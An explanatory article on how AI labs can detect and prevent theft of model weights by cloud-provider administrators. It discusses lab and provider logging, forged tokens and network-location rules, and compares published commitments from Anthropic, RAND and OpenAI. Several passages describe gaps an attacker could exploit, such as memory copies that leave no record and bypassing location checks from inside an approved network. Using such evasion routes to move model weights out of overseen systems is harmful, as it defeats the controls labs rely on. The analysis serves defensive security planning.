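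The lab's own records may not show whether the misused administrator account reached the weights. If the administrator used the storage service, the lab should see the reads, but if they copied the memory of a machine that was already running the model, the lab might see nothing in any of its four records. It would then have to ask the provider what the account had done on that machine, and the provider may be unable to answer if it doesn't log memory access. An outbound count could still help, but only if it was taken at a boundary the administrator didn't control.

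Preparation makes the most difference when a token is forged. If the lab's staff log in through a separate identity company, the lab can check each staff read in the storage log against that company's login records. A read under the name of an engineer who hadn't logged in that day would be strong evidence of forgery. This works less well for automated programs, which do most of the reading in a training run. They get their tokens from the provider's own systems, so the lab has no separate login record to check against.

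Anthropic also rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. This is meant to make a stolen token useless on an attacker's own machines. An attacker already inside an approved network could get past this rule, and so might one who can change how the provider's software applies it.

### What labs say about their hosts

RAND wrote its 2024 report mainly to help labs prevent theft. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report describes 38 ways to attack weights and defines security levels by how capable an attacker each should withstand (Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report). RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. It also identified at least five settings in which labs have to protect weights, according to Fierce Network's *AWS’ VP of Infrastructure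 Services thinks more people need to focus on*: training, research, internal use, public services and customers' own premises. Each could be on a different company's machines, so a lab may have to verify separately for each setting that its weights were not reached.

Anthropic's fairly detailed February 2026 report on its protections names "cloud infrastructure compromise" as one of six kinds of attack the company plans for. The listed controls include a second employee's approval for access to weights, hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts, and central monitoring for suspicious patterns. The list doesn't include a promise of notice from cloud providers, access to their logs, or a right to investigate after a breach. Anthropic removed some details from the public version for safety reasons, and its contracts may well cover these points.

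Anthropic designed its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies, and says they don't cover sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack. According to its July 2026 system card, Claude Opus 5 has the same ASL-3 protections as the earlier Opus 4.8. According to ai.rud.is, the August risk report adds that no frontier developer can currently stop attackers as capable as those insiders and states, and that Anthropic's exposure is growing as it rents from providers whose security varies in maturity. The public version of the report lists ten controls and redacts caveats on six, without identifying which six.

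It's unclear whether "insiders" includes a cloud provider's staff. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that it doesn't. Anthropic's policy at the time promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, so he thought the policy had to protect against a Google, Amazon or Microsoft executive who ordered staff to copy Claude from a server. He considered such an attempt unlikely, with around a 6% chance that any of the three companies would make one within a year.

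An Anthropic employee replied that ASL-3 protections applied in all its cloud environments, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners. Another said that a theft backed by a partner's executives was out of scope, because Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard in May 2025. He doubted that a partner would attempt such a theft, and said he would push for clearer wording. Anthropic staff also gave the impression that the company was well protected against partners' employees who had physical access to the machines but no authority to access the weights.

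The February 2026 report still defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Read literally, this could include the provider's data centre engineers. If it does, Anthropic doesn't claim in its published standard to stop the administrator in the table. If it doesn't, Anthropic is claiming strong protection against most of those engineers, based on evidence that outsiders can't see.

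OpenAI once treated its host as part of the trusted group. In an older statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, it named Microsoft as its technology partner and described giving everyone else access through an API, so that the weights "remain controlled". OpenAI has since added other hosts, including AWS. Google trains its main models on its own machines, so after an intrusion it would hold both the lab's records and the provider's, and wouldn't need to wait for another company's notice.

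Anthropic may move partly in that direction. In October 2026 it added security goals for buildings and machines, because it is building its own data centres and renting more bare-metal machines, on which the customer runs nearly all the software. On such machines a lab could install its own meters and keep its own host logs, though the provider's staff may still be able to reach the hardware. Anthropic also wants central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027.

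Anthropic has asked for a broader notification rule than the state laws provide. Under its June 2026 policy framework, copying a covered model's weights without authorisation would be a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt (Anthropic, 2026). A developer under such a law could still depend on its provider to learn that the provider's own administrator had copied the weights.
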